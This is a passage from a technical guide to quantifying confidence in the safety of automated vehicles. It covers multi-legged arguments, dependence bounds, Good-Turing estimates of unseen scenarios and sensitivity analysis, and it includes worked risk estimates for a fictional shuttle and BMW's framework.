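Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, analysed how much a second line of argument adds to the first. In their example, the claim is that a safety system fails on at most one demand in 1,000. One leg is a run of 4,602 tests without a failure, and the other is a proof that the system meets its specification. The tests rely on an oracle to decide whether each output is correct. Engineers usually derive the oracle from the specification, so if one is wrong, the other probably is too.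 They pessimistically assume that the proof always succeeds if the specification is wrong, and that the tests never show a failure if the oracle is wrong.

Suppose the specification and the oracle each have a 20% chance of being wrong, and the proof is otherwise infallible. Under one of Littlewood and Wright's sets of beliefs about the system, the doubt that remains after both legs succeed is 0.02% if the specification and oracle are never wrong together, 2.4% if their errors are independent, and 9.8% if they are always wrong together. Only the dependence between the errors changes across the three cases.

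In the paper's most encouraging example, each leg alone leaves a doubt of 12%, and the two together leave 4.5%. Multiplying the doubts would have given 1.4%. But even 4.5% is optimistic. Although the paper describes errors in the specification and the oracle as positively associated, the probabilities it lists imply a negative association. They make the oracle wrong 62% of the time when the specification is right and only 29% of the time when the specification is wrong. Reversing the sign of the association in the same formula leaves a doubt of about 9%, so the second leg removes only about a quarter of the 12%.

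### When good news lowers confidence

Favourable evidence can reduce confidence in a claim. In one of Littlewood and Wright's examples, an assessor is 99.6% confident in the claim before testing. The system then passes 17,921 tests without a failure, and the assessor's confidence drops to 66.8%.

The reason is that a sound system would probably have failed some of the tests. This assessor expects such a system to fail about once in 2,500 demands, which easily meets the claim but should produce about seven failures in 17,921 tests. The chance of seeing none is about 0.2%, whereas a wrong oracle would certainly report none. The probability that both the oracle and the specification are wrong therefore rises from 0.4% to 33%, and a system built to a wrong specification probably doesn't meet the claim.

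A successful proof can also undermine successful tests. Another example gives these confidences in the claim:

| | Without the proof | With the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tests | 80.0% | 96.6% |
| With 10,006 failure-free tests | 99.96% | 96.7% |

The proof and the tests each raise confidence on their own, but adding the proof to the tests multiplies the remaining doubt by almost 90. The assessor believes that hardly any system is free of faults, so only about 1% would pass a proof against a correct specification, while every system passes against a wrong one. The successful proof therefore raises the probability that the specification is wrong from 0.04% to 3.7%. This also makes the oracle more likely to be wrong, so the tests become much weaker evidence.

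Littlewood and Wright concede that some beliefs in this example look unrealistic, such as near-certainty at the start that the specification is correct, and they leave open whether real experts hold beliefs that produce the effect. They also searched for the reverse case, in which adding successful tests to a successful proof lowers confidence, and found none. In one case they found, tests that raise confidence from 59% to 71% without the proof raise it by less than 0.01 percentage points with it.

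The effect is a reason to check the specification and the oracle separately. A second team could write the oracle from the original safety requirements, without seeing the specification.

### Bounds that hold without independence

When an assessor cannot tell how two events are related, their separate probabilities still limit the chance that both happen. If the probabilities are a and b, then

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(a, b).

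The upper limit holds because the two events cannot happen together more often than either one happens. The lower limit holds because the chance that at least one happens, a + b − P(both), cannot exceed 1. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004) note in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* that no tighter limits are possible without information about the dependence.

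Suppose the shuttle's detector and its range sensor each fail on one demand in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail together on one demand in a million. Without that assumption, the rate of joint failure could be anywhere from zero to one in 1,000, so a conservative estimate must be 1,000 times higher than the one that assumes independence. The Littlewood-Rushby product avoids this problem only because one of its factors is the probability of a permanent fault.

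Even a weak association matters when failures are rare. With a correlation r between the two events,

P(both) = ab + r√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)).

With a correlation of 0.1, which many analysts would regard as negligible, both sensors fail on about one demand in 9,900, roughly 100 times the rate if they failed independently. Knowing only that the association is positive doesn't help either, because it raises the lower limit to ab but leaves the upper limit unchanged.

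To lower the upper limit, testers need to know how often the detector fails when the range sensor has failed. If they examine 300 range-sensor failures and the detector works every time, it fails on at most 1% of such occasions with 95% confidence, and both fail on at most one demand in 100,000. Ordinary driving would take about 300,000 demands to produce 300 range-sensor failures, as many as a direct test of the combined failure. Testers can avoid this driving by staging the failures, for example in artificial fog, but the result then applies only if the staged failures are like the natural ones.

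Dependence between failures matters much less when either failure alone causes harm. In an example from Ferson and colleagues, two events have probabilities of 0.001 and 0.002, so the chance that at least one happens is between 0.002 and 0.003, however the events are related.

The same limits apply to confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that if two arguments each deserve 49% confidence, their combined support for a claim could be anywhere from 49% to 98%. It would be 74% if the arguments were independent. However, the two probabilities used to calculate these limits must already take all the evidence into account. In Littlewood and Wright's example, the 0.04% doubt after testing no longer applies once the proof has succeeded.

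### A proof and a test that disagree

Suppose that a proof rules out an event and a test log then shows it. According to the log, the shuttle's monitor did not command braking although the distance had fallen below the stopping distance. An assessor who had treated the proof as certain could only blame the log. One who had kept some doubt can compare the possible explanations, here with invented figures:

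| Explanation | Probability before the test | Chance that it produces such an entry | Probability after the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unproved code passes the monitor a wrong distance | 2% | 30% | 62% |
| The log's clocks are out of step | 1% | 30% | 31% |
| The vehicle runs a different software version | 0.5% | 10% | 5% |
| The proof or its tool is faulty | 0.1% | 10% | 1% |

The last column is the product of the two before it, scaled to total 100%. The proof is probably still valid, but there is a 69% chance that the shuttle really failed to command braking. The operator should therefore treat the failure as real while engineers investigate, starting with the code around the monitor.

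### Simulation and road data that disagree

Suppose a simulated shuttle fails on 200 of 100,000 demands, or 2 per 1,000, while the real one fails on 9 of 1,000. If the real shuttle's failure rate were also 2 per 1,000, only about one in 4,200 tests of 1,000 demands would produce nine or more failures. The 95% interval is 1.7 to 2.3 failures per 1,000 demands for the simulation and 4.1 to 17 for the road, so the two intervals do not overlap.

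Pooling the counts would give 2.1 per 1,000, because simulated demands outnumber real ones 100 to one. Pooling is the worst choice because it hides the conflict, much as Dempster's rule does.

Discarding the simulation leaves the road estimate of 9 per 1,000. To discard a source, an assessor needs a reason that would still apply if the result had been welcome, such as wrong settings in the sensor model, and not just that the result looks too high.

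Widening the interval to cover both sources gives 1.7 to 17 per 1,000. This is a reasonable temporary answer, but it is valid only if at least one source is accurate for the conditions of use. *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures* (Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2003) reviews methods for combining sources that agree or conflict.

Revising the model means finding out where the sources conflict. Suppose that eight of the nine real failures happened in 100 demands with low sun. The failure rate is then 8% in low sun and about what the simulation predicts in the other 900 demands. The revised estimate is 3.6 failures per 1,000 demands on a route with low sun on 2% of demands, but about 25 per 1,000 on a route with low sun on 30%, which is well above the top of the widened interval.

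An analyst who tries enough conditions when revising an explanation will find one that explains almost any set of failures, so the new explanation needs to be tested on new data. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) describes a procedure with this safeguard. Researchers use statistical tests to find scenes where real laser-sensor data do not fit a Bayesian network. Experts study these scenes and suggest causes, which the researchers add to the network before testing it again.

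### Estimating how much is missing

Evidence can also be missing because nobody has yet met a situation. I. J. Good and Alan Turing found a way to estimate how often this will happen, which *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) traces to their work on the Enigma cipher. If n recorded cases include f₁ kinds that occur exactly once, then

P(next case is of an unseen kind) ≈ f₁/n.

This is because each recorded case, had it come last, would have been new only if no other case was of the same kind. That is true of f₁ of the n cases.

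Suppose the shuttle's operator sorts 10,000 encounters into kinds, such as "cyclist overtaking in rain", and 120 of those kinds appear only once. About 1.2% of future encounters, or one in 83, will then be of a kind not in the records.

The method also covers kinds with a few examples. As *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) explains, the number of kinds seen k + 1 times provides an estimate of how often kinds seen k times will recur. If 50 kinds occur twice and 30 occur three times, the share of future encounters whose kind has fewer than three examples is about

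(120 + 2 × 50 + 3 × 30) / 10,000 = 3.1%.

*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) proposes this type of measure for machine learning. It reports that about 95% of use falls in kinds with fewer than five examples, both for wearable motion sensors and for 275 hospital admissions. But its calculations use each kind's observed share, which is zero for an unseen kind, so the results leave out the unseen cases that Good and Turing's method was meant to capture.

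The 95% also depends on how finely the researchers divided the data. With 275 admissions split by diagnosis code, few codes could reach five examples. The shuttle's operator could likewise find no unseen encounters by using only "person" and "vehicle" as kinds, or find that all are unseen by counting each encounter as its own kind. The kinds have to reflect differences that affect whether the shuttle fails.

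The cases must also be independent. If the operator counted camera images instead of encounters, even the rarest kind would appear in many consecutive images. Almost no kind would have only one example, so the estimate would fall to nearly zero even though the operator had learned nothing new.

The estimate's precision is also limited. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case average squared error at no more than about 0.618/n. With 10,000 encounters, that allows a typical error of up to 0.8 percentage points on an estimate of 1.2%. Guaranteeing a typical error of at most 0.01 points for any distribution would take about 62 million encounters.

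The method assumes that future encounters come from the same mix as past ones, so it fails when that mix changes. If a company starts renting electric scooters beside the route, for example, the old records cannot show how often the shuttle will meet them. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) argue in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* that a new type of scenario can always be found, even without such a change.

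The estimate also does not account for severity. The unseen 1.2% might be oddly shaped delivery carts or children lying in the road. Pal and colleagues define a version that weights each kind by its consequences, but nobody can assign a weight to a kind they haven't thought of.

### What to put in the gap

An assessor still needs a failure probability for the unseen encounters. Suppose that the shuttle fails on one demand in 10,000 among known kinds, and treat each encounter as a demand. The results for different treatments of the unseen 1.2% are:

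| Treatment | Assumed failure probability in unseen kinds | Overall failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic default | 100% | 1 in 83 |
| Interval | 0% to 100% | 1 in 10,100 to 1 in 83 |
| Value from kinds seen once | at most 5.2% | at most 1 in 1,400 |
| Limit on use | 100% for the tenth that the shuttle fails to recognise | 1 in 770 |

The pessimistic default needs no further evidence, but it is useful only when the gap is small. Unlike the default, the interval shows how much the result depends on what is unknown. However, it settles a decision only if both ends lead to the same one.

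The value in the third row assumes that the shuttle failed in 2 of the 120 encounters whose kind appears only once in the records. These 120 encounters are the best available stand-ins for unseen kinds, since no other recorded encounter was of the same kind. They stop being a fair sample once developers have used them to improve the detector.

Limiting use reduces the risk itself. In this example, the shuttle recognises 90% of unfamiliar encounters and stops safely. That figure needs its own evidence, and stopping can be dangerous on a busy road. The operator could instead avoid the streets or hours that produce most of the kinds of encounter recorded only once, although this would make the service less useful.

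### Choosing the next test

Sensitivity analysis shows which uncertain input contributes most to the uncertainty in the result. *Sensitivity in Risk Analyses with Uncertain Numbers* (Ferson and Tucker, 2006) describes a method called pinching. The analyst treats one input as known exactly, recalculates, and notes how much the range of the result shrinks.

Suppose that the shuttle's failure probability is at most

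m·c + u·f + b,

where m is the chance that the detector misses, c the chance that the range sensor misleads when the detector misses, u the share of unseen encounters, f the failure probability in them, and b the chance that the brakes fall short. With the ranges below, the result lies between one in 29,000 and one in 495. Fixing each input in turn gives:

| Input | Range | Fixed at | New upper end | Reduction in width |
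|---|---|---|---|---|
| m | 0.05% to 0.2% | 0.1% | 1 in 660 | 25% |
| c | 1% to 50% | 10% | 1 in 820 | 43% |
| u | 0.5% to 2% | 1% | 1 in 660 | 26% |
| f | 0.5% to 5% | 2% | 1 in 700 | 34% |
| b | 0.0005% to 0.002% | 0.001% | 1 in 500 | 1% |

The best target for further testing is c, the link between the two sensors. More brake tests would hardly change the estimate. Assessors who had assumed the sensors were independent would have had no range for c, so they would have missed the most useful test.

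The ranking depends on the value at which the analyst fixes each input. For example, learning that c is 50% would narrow the range by only 12%. It therefore makes sense to try several values for each input, and to assume the precision a real test could achieve instead of exact knowledge.

The same exercise can be done on a Bayesian network. In Bloomfield and Rushby's software-testing network, requiring a testable specification cuts the doubt that remains after a passed test from 0.51% to 0.15%.

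Reviewing old logs to improve the estimate of u could still be the better first step, because it might take only a few days, although it would narrow the range less than measuring c. To measure c, the shuttle's testers would have to stage approaches with dummies in fog or glare until the detector had missed a dummy perhaps 100 times, checking the range sensor each time.

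## A worked estimate for a system with a learned detector

Engineers need a system risk model to estimate the whole shuttle's risk from evidence about its separate parts. The model describes how failures of those parts combine and lead to harm.

### System risk models

A fault tree works backwards from an unwanted event, here "the shuttle does not brake in time". This happens only if the main channel and the monitor both fail, so an AND gate joins the two. The monitor fails if its logic or specification is wrong or if its range sensor gives it bad data, so an OR gate joins those. For independent inputs with probabilities a and b, an AND gate gives ab and an OR gate gives a + b − ab.

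An event sequence works forwards from a dangerous situation to an injury. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, calculate the risk from one type of situation as

injuries per hour = situations per hour × P(wrong reaction) × P(collision) × P(injury),

where each probability assumes that the previous step has happened.

Fault trees and simple event sequences treat every event as something that either happens or doesn't. A late detection fits neither case, because the car may still slow down enough to prevent an injury. They also make shared causes awkward to represent. Rain, for example, shortens the distance at which a sensor detects an obstacle and lengthens the car's stopping distance. Werling and colleagues therefore use a Bayesian network whose nodes can hold distances and speeds, and estimate the risk by random sampling. The computer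 draws a speed, an obstacle position, a detection distance for each sensor and so on, works out the collision speed, and looks up the chance of injury. It repeats this many times and averages the chances of injury. Analysts can account for an uncertain failure probability by drawing a new value for it each time.

### BMW's framework

This is the method behind BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h and lets the driver look away from the road. The paper's numbers are illustrative, not results for the real car.

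In the main example, the vehicle ahead steers round a car that has stopped partly in the lane. Werling and colleagues assume that this happens once every 50 hours, that a collision is certain if the system does not react, and that 10% of collisions are fatal. If the system never reacted, there would be one fatal crash every 500 hours. To limit fatal crashes to one in a billion hours, the system may fail to react at most once in two million encounters.

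No test programme can stage that many encounters, so the design has three channels, using radar, camera and lidar, and brakes when at least two of them request it. In 1,000 staged encounters, the channels fail 0, 1 and 2 times. The framework estimates each failure probability as

(failures + 1) / (trials + 2),

which is the average under a uniform prior, one that treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If the channels fail independently, at least two fail together about 1.1 times in 100,000 encounters. Reaching the same estimate by testing the whole system would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure, 100 times as many.

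The result is still 22 times the allowed rate, and it depends heavily on the assumption that the channels fail independently. If every failure of the weakest channel coincided with a failure of one of the others, two channels would fail together about 3 times in 1,000, over 270 times more often than if failures were independent.

The full simulation takes speeds and positions from customers' cars, detection distances from a test track and injury probabilities from accident data. With 100,000 samples, it gives 5.6 ± 1.1 severe or fatal injuries per 100,000 encounters, or about 1.1 per million hours. Human drivers in the example cause 0.15 per million hours in all situations combined, so the rate for this one situation is about seven times the whole budget.

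Outright failure of two channels can account for at most a fifth of this risk, so most of it must come from late detections. A sensitivity analysis identifies the car's speed as an important factor, because at higher speeds the sensors detect the obstacle later and the car needs longer to stop. The engineers in the example limit how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the next lane, because queues there leave cars stopped across the line. They reject a lower top speed because it would make the system much less useful, and faster sensor reactions because they would cause more needless braking. The paper says that a suitable limit on the speed difference meets the budget but gives no new figure.

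The margin of 1.1 covers only sampling randomness. It excludes uncertainty about the sensors' failure rates, the injury data and the assumption of independence. The calculation also excludes software bugs, because the framework relies on development standards to make them rare enough. Werling and colleagues know of no method that can guarantee a complete list of hazards. They do not publish a residual risk for the real car, so nobody outside the company can compare the estimate with the car's record.

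### Test distances for emergency braking

Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, start from the road test instead. They ask how far a car must drive to show that its emergency braking system rarely brakes needlessly, since needless braking can cause a rear-end collision. Following an example in ISO 21448, they take the rate of rear-end collisions among human drivers as the acceptable rate A. By the formula for failure-free tests, the car must then drive a distance of 3/A without any needless braking to show with 95% confidence that the rate of needless braking is below A.

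The paper rates ten ways of shortening this distance. One is to account for needless braking that harms nobody. Suppose another car is close behind in one case out of ten, and half of those cases end in a collision. The system may then brake needlessly 20 times as often, and the test distance falls by a factor of 20. Another way is to measure how often the system wrongly predicts a collision and, separately, how often a wrong prediction leads to braking. Wrong predictions are more frequent than needless braking, so a shorter test can measure their rate. The probability that a wrong prediction leads to braking may have to come from recordings made with an older system, and Betschinske and colleagues know of no established way to show that such recordings are still valid.

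Changing the statistical method helps less. A sequential test lets engineers stop as soon as the evidence is clear enough. But at 99% confidence, it can require less driving than the fixed test only if they accept more than about a 92% chance that a good system fails the test.

Betschinske and colleagues conclude that every approach has substantial shortcomings and that none can fully replace road testing. They rate the approaches by their own judgement and do not estimate the risk of any real vehicle. They consider the mathematics of redundancy, the basis of BMW's design, well developed. But they warn that engineers must look inside the system to check that the channels are independent, and that a fully independent second channel for a complex function is usually too expensive. Neither paper offers a general method for combining road, test-track and simulator results, and Popov lists this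 among the open problems.

### Inputs for the shuttle

All the numbers in this example are fictional. The main channel, made up of the learned detector and the software that acts on it, had no failures in 3,000 real trials. Its failure probability p is therefore at most one in 1,000, with 95% confidence. More simulation would not lower this limit, because the simulator might miss some kinds of failure, and 3,000 real trials cannot rule out that these occur as often as once in 1,000 demands.

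Experts are 95% confident that the monitor's proof and specification are both right, which leaves a doubt q of 5%. As Littlewood and Rushby do, the calculation assumes the worst about a faulty monitor, namely that it fails whenever the main channel does. The monitor also relies on its range sensor, which misleads it on one demand in 1,000. If c is the chance that the sensor misleads the monitor on a demand where the main channel fails, then

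P(shuttle fails) ≤ p · [q + (1 − q) · c].

If the sensor and the main channel fail independently, c is 0.001 and the result is

0.001 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001) = 0.000051,

or 5.1 failures in 100,000 demands. This is an average of two very different possibilities. If the monitor's logic and specification are right, both channels fail once in a million demands. If they are wrong, the figure is one in 1,000. The assessor doesn't know which of the two shuttles the operator has, but neither of them fails 5.1 times in 100,000 demands.

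Heavy rain could affect both the camera and the range sensor. If the sensor misleads the monitor on a tenth of the demands where the main channel fails, the limit rises to one in 6,900. If it does so on all of them (c = 1), the monitor adds no protection and the limit is one in 1,000, 20 times the result for independent failures.

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, give a bound that does not assume independent failures. If a monitor with no design fault still fails on a share ε of demands, the bound is

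ε(1 − q) + p·q.

With ε at one in 1,000, this bound is also exactly one in 1,000. With a better range sensor that misled the monitor only once in 10,000 demands, the bound would fall to one in 6,900, even if all those occasions coincided with failures of the main channel.

### Carrying the remaining doubt through

The limit on the main channel's failure probability has only 95% confidence. To get a single average failure probability, the assessor has to treat this 95% as a degree of belief and decide how likely the main channel is to fail if the limit is wrong. In the worst case, it always fails. The formula x + y − xy, with x at 5% and y at 0.1%, then gives an average of about 5.1% for the main channel.

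The monitor may not lower this figure, because the 5% doubts about the main channel and about the monitor could have the same cause, such as a hazard missing from both the trials and the monitor's specification. At worst, the two are useless in exactly the same cases, and the average for the whole shuttle is also about 5.1%. If the doubts are independent and the failures are too, the average is about one in 385.

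Under the uniform prior, the main channel's average failure probability after 3,000 trials without a failure is 1/3,002, about 150 times lower than the worst case. Yet in both calculations, about 95% of the belief lies at or below a failure probability of one in 1,000.

The two calculations differ mainly in how they treat the other 5%. The calculation with the uniform prior uses the whole test record. A channel that failed as often as once in 100 demands would have had less than one chance in a trillion of passing all 3,000 trials, so such channels get almost no probability. Within the doubtful 5%, the average failure probability is only about one in 750. The worst-case calculation uses only the 95% confidence statement, not the trials behind it, so it can assign the whole 5% to a channel that would have failed every trial.

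| Figure used for the main channel | Independent failures and doubts | Worst-case overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Average under a uniform prior, 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 59,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| Limit at 95% confidence, 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 19,600 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Worst-case average, 5.1% | 1 in 385 | 5.1% |

If the trials are sound, 5.1% is far too pessimistic, but the estimate of one in 3,000 depends on that condition. If there is a 1% chance that the trials left out some condition that makes the main channel fail on 5% of real demands, the average rises from one in 3,000 to about one in 1,200.

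The average also depends on the prior. Betschinske and colleagues discuss Jeffreys' prior, a common alternative that puts more weight near zero and would halve the average to about one in 6,000. They recommend the uniform prior until there is a standard way to turn expert knowledge into a prior.

Conservative Bayesian inference is a middle course. Suppose that, before the trials, the assessor can defend only 10% confidence that the main channel fails at most once in 10,000 demands. After the 3,000 trials, the worst-case average probability of failure per demand is about one in 2,100. This estimate makes far better use of the trials than the 5.1% figure, but it also assumes that they were independent and representative.

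### Harm per year

Suppose the operator runs ten shuttles for 3,000 hours a year each, and each meets a demand every ten hours. The fleet then meets 3,000 demands a year. If half of all failures to brake end in a collision, 20% of collisions cause a serious injury and 2% cause a death, the expected harm is:

| System failure probability | Failures per year | Serious injuries per year | Deaths per year |
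|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 19,600 (independent failures) | 0.15 | 0.015 | 0.0015 |
| 1 in 6,900 (sensor misleads in a tenth of main-channel failures) | 0.44 | 0.044 | 0.0044 |
| 1 in 1,000 (sensor misleads in all of them) | 3 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| 5.1% (worst-case average) | 153 | 15 | 1.5 |

The fleet seriously injures someone about once in 65 years if the failures are independent, and about once in three years if they always coincide.

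The 153 failures in the last row are a weighted average of two cases, a 5% chance that the shuttles fail on all 3,000 demands and a 95% chance of about three failures. No real year would have 153 failures. If the shuttles failed on every demand, the operator would stop the service within days.

The fleet drives 30,000 hours a year, so if the main channel and the monitor fail independently, the death rate is about 5 per 100 million hours, half the European Union's indicative value of 10⁻⁷ per hour. If the monitor fails whenever the main channel does, the rate is ten times the indicative value. The rate stays within that value only if the sensor causes the monitor to fail in at most about 5% of main-channel failures.

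### Which inputs matter most

The next table starts from the result for independent failures and changes one input at a time. The last column divides the highest estimate of yearly harm by the lowest:

| Input | Range | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the sensor misleads the monitor when the main channel fails (c) | 0.1% to 100% | 20 |
| Doubt about the monitor's proof and specification (q) | 1% to 10% | 9 |
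| Chance that a failure to brake ends in a collision | 25% to 100% | 4 |
| Chance that a collision causes a serious injury | 10% to 40% | 4 |
| Main channel's failure probability (p) | 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 3 |
| Demands per year | 2,000 to 6,000 | 3 |
| Sensor's overall failure rate, if independent | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 | 1.2 |

The ranking depends on the starting point. If the sensor misleads the monitor whenever the main channel fails, doubt about the proof has no effect, because the monitor cannot help even if its logic is perfect. The sensor's overall failure rate comes last only because the table is based on an assumption of independence. Without that assumption, reducing the rate from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 improves the limit almost sevenfold.

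The model itself also affects the ranking. In Popov's model of highway driving, failures of the safety monitor had the largest effect. Hazards arise more than 150 times an hour, so even a one-in-a-million chance of an accident at each correctly perceived hazard adds up to roughly 80% over 9,100 hours. Piazzoni and colleagues had found the length of detection gaps decisive, but how long the car overlooked a hazard made almost no difference in Popov's model. This is apparently because the model gives every overlooked hazard a fixed chance of ending in an accident, regardless of how long the car overlooks it.

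For the shuttle, c is again the input most worth testing, this time in heavy rain. If the range sensor gave no misleading reading in about 57 staged failures of the main channel, we could be 95% confident that c is at most about 5%. Together with the 95% confidence in the main channel's limit, that would give at least 90% confidence that the fleet meets the indicative value, provided the other inputs are right and the staged rain resembles real rain.

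### How to present the result

A reader who sees only "5.1 failures in 100,000 demands" cannot tell that the figure depends on independence. The operator could report the result like this:

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Failure to brake in time | At most 1 in 19,600 to 1 in 1,000 demands, depending on how often both channels fail together |
| Expected harm | At most 0.015 to 0.3 serious injuries a year for ten shuttles |
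| Confidence | 95% that the main channel fails on at most 1 demand in 1,000, from 3,000 trials without a failure |
| Expert judgement | 95% that the monitor's proof and specification are right |
| Assumptions | Independent trials that match the route, unchanged software, 3,000 demands a year, and the stated chances of collision and injury |
| Missing evidence | Range sensor readings when the main channel fails, brake failures, needless braking, and situations absent from the trials |

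Both ends of the interval are upper limits, under different assumptions about the sensor. The true failure probability could be lower than one in 19,600, because 3,000 trials are too few to measure the failure rate of a very reliable channel. The upper end includes no risk reduction from the monitor, so it doesn't depend on the experts' confidence in the proof.

The table lists the confidence from the trials separately from the assumptions. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) make a similar distinction in their safety case templates, which list statistical doubt separately from doubt about whether the assumptions hold. They describe the rules for combining the two as a research topic, so the operator should not present 95% as the confidence in the whole table.

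The missing evidence can also change the result. The brakes serve both channels, so if they fall short on one demand in 100,000, that rate adds directly to the total. It would raise the lower end of the interval by about a fifth, to one in 16,400, but the upper end by only 1%.
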